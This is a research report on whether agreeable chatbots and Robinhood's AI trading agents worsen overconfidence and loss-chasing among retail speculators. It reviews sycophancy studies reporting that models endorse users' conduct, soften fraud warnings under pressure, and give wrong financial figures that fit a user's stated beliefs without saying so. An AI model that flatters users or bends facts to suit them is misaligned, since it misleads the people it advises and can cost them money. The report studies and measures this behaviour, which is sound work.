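# Whether agreeable chatbots worsen overconfidence and loss-chasing in retail speculative trading

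## Retail speculation, the chatbots traders use, and the argument to be tested

Retail traders are non-professional individuals who trade with their own money. Some of their trading is speculative, meaning short-term or highly risky trading for quick price gains, such as buying and selling the same share within a day or betting with borrowed money on the price of a cryptocurrency. Many retail traders now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about their trades, and since 2026 some have let software built on the same language models place the orders. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and retail traders have a long record of overrating their skill, trading too often and raising their bets after a loss. An agreeable chatbot might make those habits worse, but the argument that it does has several steps, any of which could be wrong.

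### A 10,000-dollar account

Suppose a trader spends 10,000 dollars on 100 shares at 100 dollars each, and the price falls 5 percent in a week. The trader has a paper loss of 500 dollars, which a recovery could still undo. Selling the shares at that price makes it a realised loss. Someone who plans to keep the shares for twenty years can mostly ignore the fall, but a speculator is trying to profit from short-term price changes. Since a 5 percent rise would earn only 500 dollars, speculators look for ways to amplify the effect of small price moves.

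The usual way is leverage, which means borrowing, or using a contract with the same effect, to take a position larger than the trader's own stake. If the position is *L* times the stake and the price changes by a fraction *r*, the trader gains or loses *L* × *r* of the stake, before interest and fees. With *L* = 4, the trader uses the 10,000 dollars to hold 40,000 dollars' worth of shares, and the same 5 percent fall costs 2,000 dollars, a fifth of the account. With *L* = 10, a 10 percent fall would wipe out the stake, though in practice the broker closes the position somewhat earlier to protect itself.

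Ordinary customers can get both ratios. In September 2026 the American brokerage app Robinhood announced that customers could borrow to hold positions of up to four times their stake within a trading day, and up to ten times on "perpetual futures" in bitcoin and ether, according to 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks an asset's price and never expires. Bitcoin and ether are cryptocurrencies, digital tokens that trade day and night and are far more volatile than most large companies' shares.

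Options have leverage built in. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a fixed date. Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars, and a call with a fixed price of 105 that expires in a week costs 1 dollar per share. A trader spends 1,000 dollars on calls covering 1,000 shares. If the share ends the week at 108, the calls are worth 3,000 dollars, a profit of 2,000. The same money invested in shares would have earned 80. If the share ends at 104, the calls expire worthless and the trader loses the whole 1,000 dollars, despite being right that the price would rise. The share would have to end the week at 106 for the trader to break even.

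### What chatbots are, and who asks them about investments

To build a chatbot, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The result can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In a second stage, called post-training, the developers supply examples of good replies, have people rate the program's answers, and adjust it towards the answers that people rate highly. People do not always rate the truest answer highest, so one likely by-product is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or argue for the user's view because it is the user's.

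*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024), a survey of 2,175 retail investors, provides the best early baseline on how investors use these programs. About half the respondents came from Prolific, a paid survey site, and the rest were customers surveyed by Public, a brokerage app with its own chatbot. Some 47 percent had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Of these users, 41 percent did so rarely and 32 percent did so at least weekly, which makes weekly users about 15 percent of the whole sample. Respondents with more financial education used it for a wider range of tasks. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant caution that people recruited online may be readier than most investors to try such tools. Most respondents were also not speculators, since only about a quarter traded at least once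 a week.

44 percent of users had asked for help interpreting financial data, 41 percent for definitions of financial terms and 29 percent for help finding information. Blankespoor and colleagues could check these answers against behaviour, because Public also gave them more than 40,000 questions that customers had typed into Alpha, the app's chatbot. Requests to explain or interpret something, such as how healthy a company's profit margins were, were again the most common, and customers also often asked for lists of shares that met some condition. A question about profit margins gives a chatbot little to agree with, because the customer has not yet stated a view. The worry about agreeable chatbots concerns messages in which a trader presents a plan and asks for feedback, and counts of topics do not show how often traders do that.

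Chinese data more closely capture people asking for tips. Wu Fan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and three co-authors obtained more than 1.7 million stock-related queries from one of China's largest AI platforms. According to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, users typically start by asking for stock recommendations or about the state of the market. About 40 percent ask only one question about stocks, while 8.5 percent ask more than twenty, moving towards financial statements and comparisons between competitors. Queries peak during trading hours. Users react well to short, direct answers that express an opinion and badly to long or complex ones. A developer that used these reactions as ratings in post-training would be training its chatbot to sound confident.

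Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how many investors use AI, and firms that sell investments produced both of the main ones. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), which the American online bank and broker published in October, found that 75 percent of investors use AI for decisions and that 84 percent (presumably of those users) turn to it weekly. Fidelity International, an asset manager, surveyed 13,000 retail investors across Europe and Asia-Pacific. In its British results, reported in International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*, 23 percent used generative AI to support investment decisions. The share was 36 percent among those aged 18 to 34, 29 percent among those aged 35 to 54, and 5 percent among those over 55. The threefold gap between the two surveys probably reflects who answered, and what they counted as "using AI", more than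 any difference between Americans and Britons. SoFi also has its own AI tools to promote. It seems safe to say that a large minority of younger investors now consult chatbots. The number of speculative traders who do so is much less certain, because neither headline figure separates them from people who pick a fund once a year.

### From answering questions to placing orders

Until recently, a trader who liked a chatbot's answer had to open a brokerage app and enter the order. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood launched a beta (a public trial version) that removed this step for technically minded customers (Robinhood, 2026). They could connect an AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to a separate trading account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs act inside other software, and it works with Claude, ChatGPT and Grok,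 among others. The brokerages eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase allow similar connections.

Four months later, on 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a version for everyone else. Within the app, a customer names the agent, opens the separate account, picks a model and types instructions in ordinary English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a demonstration in which the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with Luna free until the end of the year. Roberts wrote that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood promised the agents only "soon", and to eligible customers in the United States. By its earnings call on 27 October, the company described them as working in the app.

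At the launch in May, agents could trade only shares. The Information reported in July that they could also trade options. By November they could trade cryptocurrencies too, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns referral fees and cites Robinhood's documentation. Agents still could not trade futures, contracts on the outcome of events, or options strategies that combine several contracts. So an agent could buy the one-week call from the example above, but not the bitcoin contract with ten times leverage.

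The agent can spend only what the customer has moved into the separate account, and the customer can cap the size of a trade. Each order needs the customer's approval unless the customer switches that setting off; approval is the default in the in-app version, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Finder reports that customers who connect an outside agent may not have the approval setting yet, but they receive a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The September announcement mentions no cap on the number of trades and no automatic stop after a run of losses, though a customer could presumably write either into the instructions. It also promises "Loops", standing instructions that an agent would carry out repeatedly, overnight if the customer wishes, but these were not yet available at the end of October.

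Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample instruction to buy another 100 dollars' worth of a share whenever it drops 2 percent or more in a day. For a patient saver, this is a way to buy more cheaply. For someone already losing money on that share, the same instruction could automate something close to loss-chasing, which means continuing or raising one's bets after a loss to win the money back.

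Agent trading is growing fast from a small base. In late September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with agent accounts and said agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Some reports treated those uses as transactions, but they also include looking up a price or a balance. Finder later gave the company's figures as about 200,000 customers and 1.6 billion dollars traded. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October call that these accounts held more than 250 million dollars, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is an average of roughly 1,250 dollars for each of the 200,000 customers. Fewer than one Robinhood customer in a hundred has an agent account, so for most retail traders a chatbot is still something to talk to rather than something that trades for them.

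Robinhood holds that customers bear any losses an agent makes with their money. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it sees a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion as being in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend.

### The argument in five premises

The comparison with a friend is useful because the case against agreeable chatbots depends on what traders would have heard elsewhere. Here, "validation" means a reply that tells users their idea, plan or feeling is sound, whether or not it is. The argument runs as follows.

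1. Chatbots validate trading ideas more than the sources traders would otherwise consult.
2. Validation raises traders' confidence or sense of control.
3. Traders so affected trade more or chase losses.
4. The extra trading costs them money.
5. The information the same chatbots give does not make up for this.

If all five claims are true, agreeable chatbots leave retail speculators poorer than they would otherwise be, but this conclusion does not follow if any one of the claims is removed.

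If chatbots approve of most plans that traders show them, the effect depends on where those traders would otherwise have gone for advice. The same replies could do harm if the chatbot replaces a cautious adviser, and reduce harm if it replaces an even more approving forum full of people who own the same share. In the Fidelity International survey, 40 percent of British retail investors had an adviser or wealth manager, 17 percent used online forums such as Reddit for financial information, and 15 percent used social media and influencers. Many traders would have asked nobody, so for them the chatbot should be compared with no advice at all.

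Validation also has to change what the trader believes. People can enjoy praise and still discount it, particularly when it comes from software they suspect of praising everyone. A trader who becomes more confident may do nothing different, or may hold a share for longer and so trade less. Extra trades are harmful only if they lose money on average after costs. Even a trade without commission has a cost, because at any moment a buyer pays slightly more than a seller receives.

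The fifth premise is needed because a chatbot that flatters a trader's plan may also give useful information, such as what an option is. Let *v* be the extra validation a trader receives, *c* the rise in confidence per unit of validation, *t* the number of extra trades per unit of confidence, and *k* the average loss on each of those trades. The harm is then *v* × *c* × *t* × *k*, which is zero if any of the four is zero. The argument holds only if this harm exceeds *B*, the value of the information. In an invented example, thirty extra trades a year at an average loss of 20 dollars would cost the trader 600 dollars, or 6 percent of the account. If the chatbot also saved the trader 200 dollars by pointing out an expensive fund, the trader would still be 400 dollars worse off. If it talked the trader out of a single leveraged bet that would have lost 2,000 dollars, the trader would come out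 well ahead.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. The premises must also hold for the same people. Even with evidence that chatbots flatter students who ask about their relationships and that overconfident men trade too much, the argument still needs evidence that chatbots flatter overconfident traders about their trades.

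Even if one of the premises is false, chatbots could still harm traders in other ways, for example by getting a company's earnings wrong. A trader who gives an agent a standing instruction and switches off approvals may also trade far more than before without feeling any more confident. Any losses from that extra trading would not depend on premises 1 and 2.

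## How agreeable chatbots are when people discuss investments

When people ask for advice about their private lives, chatbots take their side more often than other people do. There is less evidence about investments, and it is less consistent. Chatbots have sounded more optimistic about a share than members of a trading forum, but have warned more firmly about a fraud than ordinary adults. The findings depend heavily on what kind of agreement the researchers counted.

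### Sycophancy and its lookalikes

Agreement is sycophantic only when the chatbot agrees because the user holds the view, rather than because the view is sound. One way to test this is to keep the facts the same, reverse the user's opinion and see whether the reply reverses too.

The trader from the earlier example has 10,000 dollars and likes a share priced at 100. The trader writes: "This share is about to jump. I'm putting 1,000 dollars into calls at 105 that expire on Friday. Good plan?" As before, the share has to reach 106 for the trader to break even. The replies in this table are invented.

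| Kind of reply | Example | If the trader expected a fall instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "You've clearly got a feel for this market." | The same praise for the opposite view |
| One-sided argument | "Earnings come out on Thursday and the rest of the sector has done well. There's a strong case for a jump." | A list of reasons for a fall |
| Giving way under pushback | A warning that the whole 1,000 dollars could go. Then, once the trader objects: "You know this share better than I do. Go for it." | The same retreat |
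| Courtesy | "Thanks for laying that out. I think it's a poor bet, because the share has to rise 6 percent by Friday just for you to break even." | The same politeness, with a verdict that depends on the facts |
| Bullish default | "I expect the share to go up, so calls make sense." | Still expects a rise, and so disagrees |
| Misjudgement of risk | "You can't lose much, since you can always sell before Friday." | The same mistake |

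Flattery, one-sided argument and giving way are forms of sycophancy. One-sided argument is the hardest for a trader to notice, because every sentence in it can be true. A bullish default, which is a tendency to expect prices to rise whatever the user thinks, and a misjudgement of risk have different causes. Both would please this trader just as much, and the first premise of the argument covers validation from any cause. The cause still affects who is validated, because a bullish default encourages people who buy and discourages people who bet on a fall, whereas sycophancy encourages both.

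### How training comes to reward agreement

In post-training, people often rate a chatbot's replies by choosing between two replies to the same message. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer agreement, this process can give the chatbot a strong habit of agreeing.

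A simplified calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can make a chatbot much more agreeable. Suppose two replies are equally well written, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and raters pick the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time. The usual statistical model of such choices gives the probability of picking it as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the two replies' scores, so *d* is about 0.2. In the standard theory of this kind of training, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *β* is a setting that limits how far the chatbot can drift from its original behaviour. With *β* at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88 percent of the time afterwards. Real training is more complicated, partly because raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise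 it, which counteracts this effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users so heavily. According to OpenAI's later account, its automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over those testers. A trial that measures whether users like a model will not catch flattery, since flattery is one of the reasons they like it.

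### Agreement in personal advice

The broadest measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers gave 11,587 messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did.

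The average covers three sets of messages. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. Another 2,000 messages came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts where readers had judged the poster at fault. The remaining 6,560 messages described lying, forgery and other harmful conduct, and the models endorsed the conduct in 47 percent of them.

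The headline figure of 49 percent is presumably a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a rate can't be 51 percent higher than zero. If so, the models' approval rate on general advice would be about 87 percent, compared with 39 percent for people. The rates also exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests clearly did one or the other.

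Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. Those who got approval rated themselves about 25 percent higher on being in the right. Across the experiments, participants rated approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, which supports the rater preference assumed in the calculation above. Approval also raised trust in the chatbot by 6 to 9 percent and participants' stated likelihood of returning with similar questions by 13 percent, though the researchers did not observe whether anyone returned.

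In one of the experiments, participants read identical replies but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies swayed their judgement just as much. The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the measured effect may come from the disapproving replies. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. A trader who asks which call option to buy and gets a plain list might likewise take it as a sign that buying is reasonable.

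Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much lower figures from real use. The company, which develops Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 11 percent of these, or roughly 4,000, were about personal finance. An automated grader, itself a version of Claude, found sycophancy in 9 percent of all the guidance conversations. The company names spirituality (38 percent) and relationships (25 percent) as the exceptions to a generally low rate, so the rate for personal finance was presumably below both. The overall rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they did not.

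The gap between 9 percent and roughly half has several likely causes. Anthropic counted only excessive validation, across whatever people asked, while Cheng and colleagues counted any endorsement and deliberately included many cases where endorsement was wrong. Anthropic was also evaluating its own models, which were newer. Sycophancy seems to be falling in Anthropic's models. In stress tests on relationship advice, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, after training aimed at the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight rise in replies that were too discouraging or moralising.

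### Replies to r/wallstreetbets

Retail traders can already get opinions from strangers on forums such as r/wallstreetbets, a section of Reddit known for very risky bets. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025) compared those opinions with a chatbot's. The researchers took 15,206 posts from 2013 to 2022 that made a case about a particular share and had at least one direct reply from a person. They then had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from 2023, write short replies to the same posts.

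To score the replies, they gave each text to a language model and asked whether the share was more likely to go up (answer A) or down (answer B) in the short run. A language model works by assigning a score to every possible next word. If *ℓ*_A and *ℓ*_B are its scores for the two answers, the probability it assigns to a rise is

*p* = *e*^(*ℓ*_A) / (*e*^(*ℓ*_A) + *e*^(*ℓ*_B)).

For instance, when A's score exceeds B's by 2, *p* is about 0.88. Balasubramaniam and colleagues calculated *p* for the post alone and again for the post with a reply. The difference measures how much more or less bullish the reply makes the conversation read, and has no direct bearing on whether the share will rise.

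The posts alone averaged 0.63. Adding the human replies lowered the average by 0.23, to 0.40, and adding the chatbot's reply raised it by 0.03, to 0.66. The chatbot's replies were therefore about 0.26 more bullish than the human ones, mostly because the people were sceptical. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of the forum misses a good deal of criticism, but someone who would otherwise have asked nobody gets only a little extra encouragement. The forum's replies may also be an unusually harsh standard for comparison, and a language model might classify a joke at the poster's expense as a bearish opinion.

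The chatbot was more bullish than the forum on both bullish and bearish posts. On bearish posts the gap was 0.13, about half the overall figure. If the chatbot had simply agreed with people more than the forum did, it would have been more bearish than the forum on those posts. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has a bullish default.

Agreement may still contribute. The researchers repeated the test on 2,000 posts with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and found gaps of 0.56 on bullish posts and 0.17 on bearish ones. If agreement raises the scores of replies to bullish posts as much as it lowers those of replies to bearish posts, the default is about 0.37 and the agreement effect is about 0.20. This split is rough because human replies have less room to lower the score of a post that is already bearish, which would shrink the gap on bearish posts even if the chatbot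 never agreed with anyone. GPT-4o mini also did its own scoring in this test.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe the combination with a simple formula. Let *r* be the bullishness of the post, from 0 to 1, and *p*₀ the chatbot's default. Let *τ* be the weight it gives to the post, and *γ* its tendency to use decisive rather than hedged language. The bullishness of the reply is then

*m* = ((1 − *τ*)*p*₀ + *τr* − *γ*/2) / (1 − *γ*).

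Suppose *p*₀ is 0.7, *τ* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.2. A bearish post at 0.3 gets a reply at 0.5, and a bullish post at 0.8 gets a reply at 0.81. If *γ* were zero, the reply to the bullish post would be at 0.75, slightly less bullish than the post. In this model, decisive language can keep a chatbot from calming a trader who is already very optimistic. Mistral's chatbot used words such as "clearly" and "definitely" about three times as often as the same model before post-training. The Chinese data on stock queries showed that users like direct answers.

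Post-training seems to add bullishness to whatever the model absorbed from its training text. The model before post-training, or base model, has the same architecture as the chatbot and learned from the same text, but was not trained to be an assistant. When the base model did the scoring, its own replies scored only 0.02 higher than the human ones on average, compared with 0.11 for the chatbot's. When the chatbot did the scoring, both sets of replies scored well above the human ones, and the chatbot's scored highest. Telling the chatbot to answer as a professional investor removed only about 14 percent of the gap.

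A chatbot that is more bullish than r/wallstreetbets may still be right, since the forum may be too pessimistic. Balasubramaniam and colleagues found that when the scores included the chatbot's replies, shares with more bullish scores had higher returns over the next one to five days. The link disappeared for small companies and for posts whose returns were measured from the next day or later, so some posts may have been responses to price moves that had already begun. The larger limitation is the choice of models, since Mistral-7B is tiny by current standards and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024.

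### Frauds and risky products

More capable models look much more cautious in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026). Powdthavee expected chatbots to soften their warnings to investors who were already keen on a fraudulent scheme. He tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, on twelve investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were legal but risky products, and six were frauds or close to it, such as a fund that claimed 40 percent a year with almost no volatility. The user began by either asking for an honest assessment or sounding enthusiastic, then pressed the chatbot in two further messages. He ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 3,360 conversations. For comparison, 1,201 American adults each played the adviser for one of the investments.

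None of the models endorsed a fraud in its first reply, but 13 to 14 percent of the human advisers did. GPT-4o rated the strength of each chatbot's warning from 0 to 5. Warnings about the frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones, so enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings. Pressure rarely led a model to endorse an investment that it had at first declined to endorse; this happened in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

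The models differed greatly in how their warnings changed under pressure. Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger after the user's second message, while GPT-4o's weakened by about half a point and Llama's by 0.8. GPT-4o mini's weakened by 2.3 points, from an average of 4.4 to about 2, which the scale defines as moderate caution. In one conversation, the fund had reported returns of 12 percent a year for nine years without a loss, much as Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund did. When the user claimed to have researched it, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and supplied a checklist for going ahead, though it did not say the fund was good.

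The legal but risky products, which are closer to what speculators buy, were an unregulated lending platform, a property fund with threefold leverage and a fund of bonds from companies with poor credit. The models endorsed these products in 0.5 percent of conversations, compared with 41 percent for the human advisers. This is the strongest evidence against the first premise, because a trader who asks a friend will usually be asking someone like those human advisers. Although the models rarely endorsed these products, Gemini's warnings about them averaged only 1.9, well below the 3 that Powdthavee had set as the minimum for an adequate warning, while Claude's averaged 3.6. Gemini underrated the risk before the user had applied any pressure, so sycophancy does not explain its weak warnings. The models were also wary of sensible investments, endorsing the ordinary funds in only 44 percent of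 conversations, compared with 78 percent for the human advisers.

The chatbots' instructions also affected their warnings. When Powdthavee told four of the models to maximise user satisfaction, their warnings about frauds weakened by 0.44 points but never disappeared. A brokerage app that earns money when its customers trade would have some reason to give its chatbot such instructions.

Chatbots were more bullish than people in one experiment and more cautious in another, partly because the experiments measured different things. A chatbot can predict that a share will rise and still warn against putting a tenth of one's savings into options on it. The people differed too, since forum members who enjoy picking apart a stranger's theory are more critical than survey participants trying to advise a stranger. The models in the fraud experiment were also larger and mostly newer. On this evidence,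 a chatbot probably validates a trader's ideas more than r/wallstreetbets would, but less than a friend with no financial training. The experiments did not include professional advisers, whom two-fifths of British retail investors have.

### Wrong answers that suit the user

Neither experiment gave the chatbot any background on the user. An AI agent connected to a trading account may have plenty, including past trades and stated beliefs. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, tested how such information affects accuracy. They asked eight models questions about companies' financial filings, each with a known correct answer, under several conditions. In one, the user rejected the model's answer and asked it to try again. In another, the user rejected the answer and proposed a wrong one. In a third, the researchers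 added invented details of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that conflicted with the correct answer.

When users openly disagreed with the models, accuracy fell modestly for most models and did not fall for OpenAI's. On a set of questions called FinanceBench, GPT-5.2 answered 87 percent correctly both before and after a user proposed a wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87 to 45 percent.

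The user's preferences lowered most models' scores more than open disagreement did. GPT-5.2's score fell to 49 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83 percent to 24. Both models scored 83 percent when given irrelevant background text, so distraction does not explain the drop. The drop varied with the task. On a harder test, in which the models had to find the filings and do the calculations themselves, preferences lowered GPT-5.2's score from 67 percent to 52 but did not lower Claude Opus 4.5's.

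It is debatable how much of this is sycophancy, because a model that follows a user's preferred way of calculating debt may be doing what the user wants. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked whether the models acknowledged the influence of these preferences, and they mostly did not. When the preferences reached the model through a memory tool during the harder test, GPT-5.2 acknowledged them in 2 percent of its answers and Opus 4.5 in none. A trader who has told an agent that a company is undervalued could then receive a wrong profit figure that supports this belief, with no indication of where the error came from.

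The researchers wrote the preferences to contradict the correct answers, so ordinary user profiles would mislead a model less often. The questions were also about facts in filings. A model that misstates a company's debt to suit its user might also misstate the merits of a trade, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

### Why a legal gamble may draw more agreement than a fraud

Powdthavee suggests that two aims of post-training conflict when a user is keen on a fraudulent investment. Rewarding helpfulness encourages agreement, but developers also train chatbots to avoid causing harm and tend to give that aim priority, so chatbots warn the user when the harm is clear. The harm is less clear with a one-week call option on a well-known company, which is legal, sold by a regulated broker and sometimes very profitable. Whether buying it is a mistake depends on the price, the size of the bet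 and what the trader can afford to lose. There is therefore less reason for a chatbot to object, and raters find it harder to recognise that a reply approving of the trade is worse than one that does not.

This explanation cannot be complete, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed nearly half of the messages about lying, forgery and other harmful conduct. Frauds may also be easier for models to recognize because unregistered managers, guaranteed profits and recruitment through friends are standard items in regulators' warnings, which are presumably common in the text that models learn from. Most models' first warnings were weaker when the signs were subtler, as with the fund that resembled Madoff's, and the trader's call option has none of these signs.

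The fraud experiment also differs from conversations with traders in whose idea the investment is. Telling traders that their own plan is poor criticises them, whereas warning people about a crooked fund manager does not, and may even flatter their judgement in asking. Conversations with traders may therefore be more like the personal conflicts in which chatbots often took the user's side, and the fraud experiment may understate how much chatbots agree with speculators. Powdthavee reports how warnings changed under repeated pressure only for the frauds, so his results don't establish whether the warnings about legal products would have held up.

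Researchers could settle this question by giving a chatbot the same legal trade described as the user's own plan, as a stranger's plan and as a plan the user dislikes, and then showing all three versions to the people traders would otherwise ask. None of the three finance studies did this, and the models they tested are all older than the ones Robinhood's customers could choose from in September 2026.

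## Overconfidence and the illusion of control

The argument that a chatbot's approval can cost traders money depends on that approval changing what they believe about themselves or their trades. In experiments, agreeable chatbots have made people more certain of their political opinions and more likely to think they are better than average. The best evidence on investors involves an assistant that did not flatter them, but talking with it still raised their opinion of their own ability.

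### Skill, rank, accuracy and control

Overconfident traders may overrate their skill, their rank among other traders or the accuracy of their beliefs. Suppose the trader with the 10,000-dollar account lost 5 percent last year, while the typical retail trader lost 2 percent. The trader would overrate their skill if they expected the same methods to earn 20 percent this year, and their rank if they believed that most other traders did worse. They would overrate the accuracy of their beliefs if they were 90 percent sure of predictions that come true only 60 percent of the time.

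These errors need not occur together. People can think poorly of their own returns and still believe that everyone else's are worse. The errors also lead to different mistakes. Someone who overrates their skill may give up a savings fund for day trading, whereas someone who overrates the accuracy of a single forecast may put too much money on one trade. A chatbot could encourage one error without the other. Telling a user "You've clearly got a feel for this market" could raise their opinion of their skill, while a one-sided list of reasons for a price rise could make them too sure of a forecast.

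The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence an outcome determined by chance. The psychologist Ellen Langer named it in a 1975 article. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. In another experiment, students bet on who would draw the higher card. They bet about 16 cents a round against a nervous opponent and 11 cents against a confident one, although the opponent's confidence could not affect the draw.

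Langer proposed that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it includes features common in games of skill, such as choices, practice or a rival. The lottery result could also arise because people become attached to a ticket they picked, without thinking it more likely to win. The card game result is harder to explain by attachment. Short-term trading involves many choices and rivals, and much of a share price's movement within a day is close to chance from the trader's point of view.

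Professional traders also have this illusion, and those who have it more strongly seem to do worse. *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003) studied 107 people at four London investment banks. According to Alpha Architect (2014), an investment firm that summarised the work, 52 of them were traders and the rest were managers. Participants pressed keys while a chart moved on a screen, then estimated how much they had influenced it, though the keys had no effect. Those who thought they had more influence tended to earn less and to get lower performance ratings from their managers. Daily Speculations, a website for traders, quotes a passage in which the researchers report the same pattern for desk profits but not for people skills.

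A strong sense of control may lead to bad trades, but traders with poor results may also cling to the idea that they are in control, and a correlation at one point in time cannot show which came first. Bank traders also work under risk limits and supervision that someone trading on a phone does not have. The study makes it plausible that an illusion of control costs traders money, but it does not show whether praise or agreement creates that illusion.

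### How early wins teach overconfidence

Traders can become overconfident without help from anyone. The economists Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean described how in a model they published in 2001, *Learning to Be Overconfident*. Their trader does not know whether they are skilled and has to work it out from results. Let *a* be the chance that a skilled trader's prediction is right and *b* the chance for an unskilled one. After *w* wins and *n* losses, the odds that the trader is skilled should be

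starting odds × (*a*/*b*)^*w* × ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))^*n*.

Gervais and Odean assume that people take too much credit for their successes. Their trader multiplies *a*/*b* by a factor *g* greater than 1 after each win, but treats losses correctly.

Suppose *a* is 0.7, *b* is 0.5 and the trader starts at even odds. After three wins, an unbiased trader would be 73 percent sure of being skilled, and one with a *g* of 1.1 would be 79 percent sure. That difference is small, but the bias matters more as the results accumulate. After another twenty wins and twenty losses, which is what an unskilled trader should expect, the unbiased trader would be only 8 percent sure, while the biased trader would still be 43 percent sure.

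In the model, overconfidence tends to grow early in a trading career and shrink with experience, though a trader with a strong enough bias may never learn. The people most at risk are therefore beginners who happen to start well, such as someone who bought cryptocurrency just before a general rise.

Traders also choose which results to count. The working paper *Disposed to Be Overconfident* starts from investors' well-known tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. In an experiment, people judged their ability by their realised gains and losses rather than by their whole portfolio. Dutch retail investors who had realised more gains than losses thought they had done better relative to others, even after the researchers controlled for actual performance. For example, someone who sells four shares for a profit of 50 dollars each and keeps a fifth with a paper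 loss of 500 dollars has lost 300 dollars overall, but may remember only the four gains.

A chatbot could make this worse by crediting the trader for every gain and blaming the market for every loss, which would have the same effect as raising *g*. A chatbot with access to the account could counter this by mentioning the fifth share. Both effects are conjectures, since the model and the Dutch data do not involve chatbots.

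### An assistant that raised confidence without flattery

Chatting with a chatbot may by itself raise an investor's confidence. Croom (2025) tested this in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* by separating a chatbot's help from the experience of chatting with it. In his first experiment, 264 accounting students read financial results from two fictional sportswear companies. They had five minutes per company to answer five questions, such as what the trends in its sales channels suggested about its future.

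Some students typed questions to FinGPT, an assistant Croom had built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and watched the replies appear word by word. Others saw the same replies as a fixed page of text. The rest had no assistant but could search the documents for keywords. All the students then rated how well they could answer questions about another company's finances without outside help, and took a quiz on the two companies they had read about.

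| Average result | Chat with FinGPT | Same replies as fixed text | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ability without help (1 to 11) | 6.69 | 6.22 | 6.11 |
| Sense of control over the replies (1 to 11) | 6.76 | 4.83 | not applicable |
| Quiz score (out of 10) | 6.05 | 6.65 | 4.62 |

Students who chatted rated themselves about half a point higher than those who read the fixed text, but scored lower on the quiz. Help alone greatly improved quiz scores but made almost no difference to self-ratings. Croom thinks directing a conversation makes people feel in control of the answers, which makes it harder to tell their own ability from the tool's, so they credit themselves with some of the tool's work. He suggests they also remember less because part of their attention goes to how they got the answers, and because they expect to be able to ask again.

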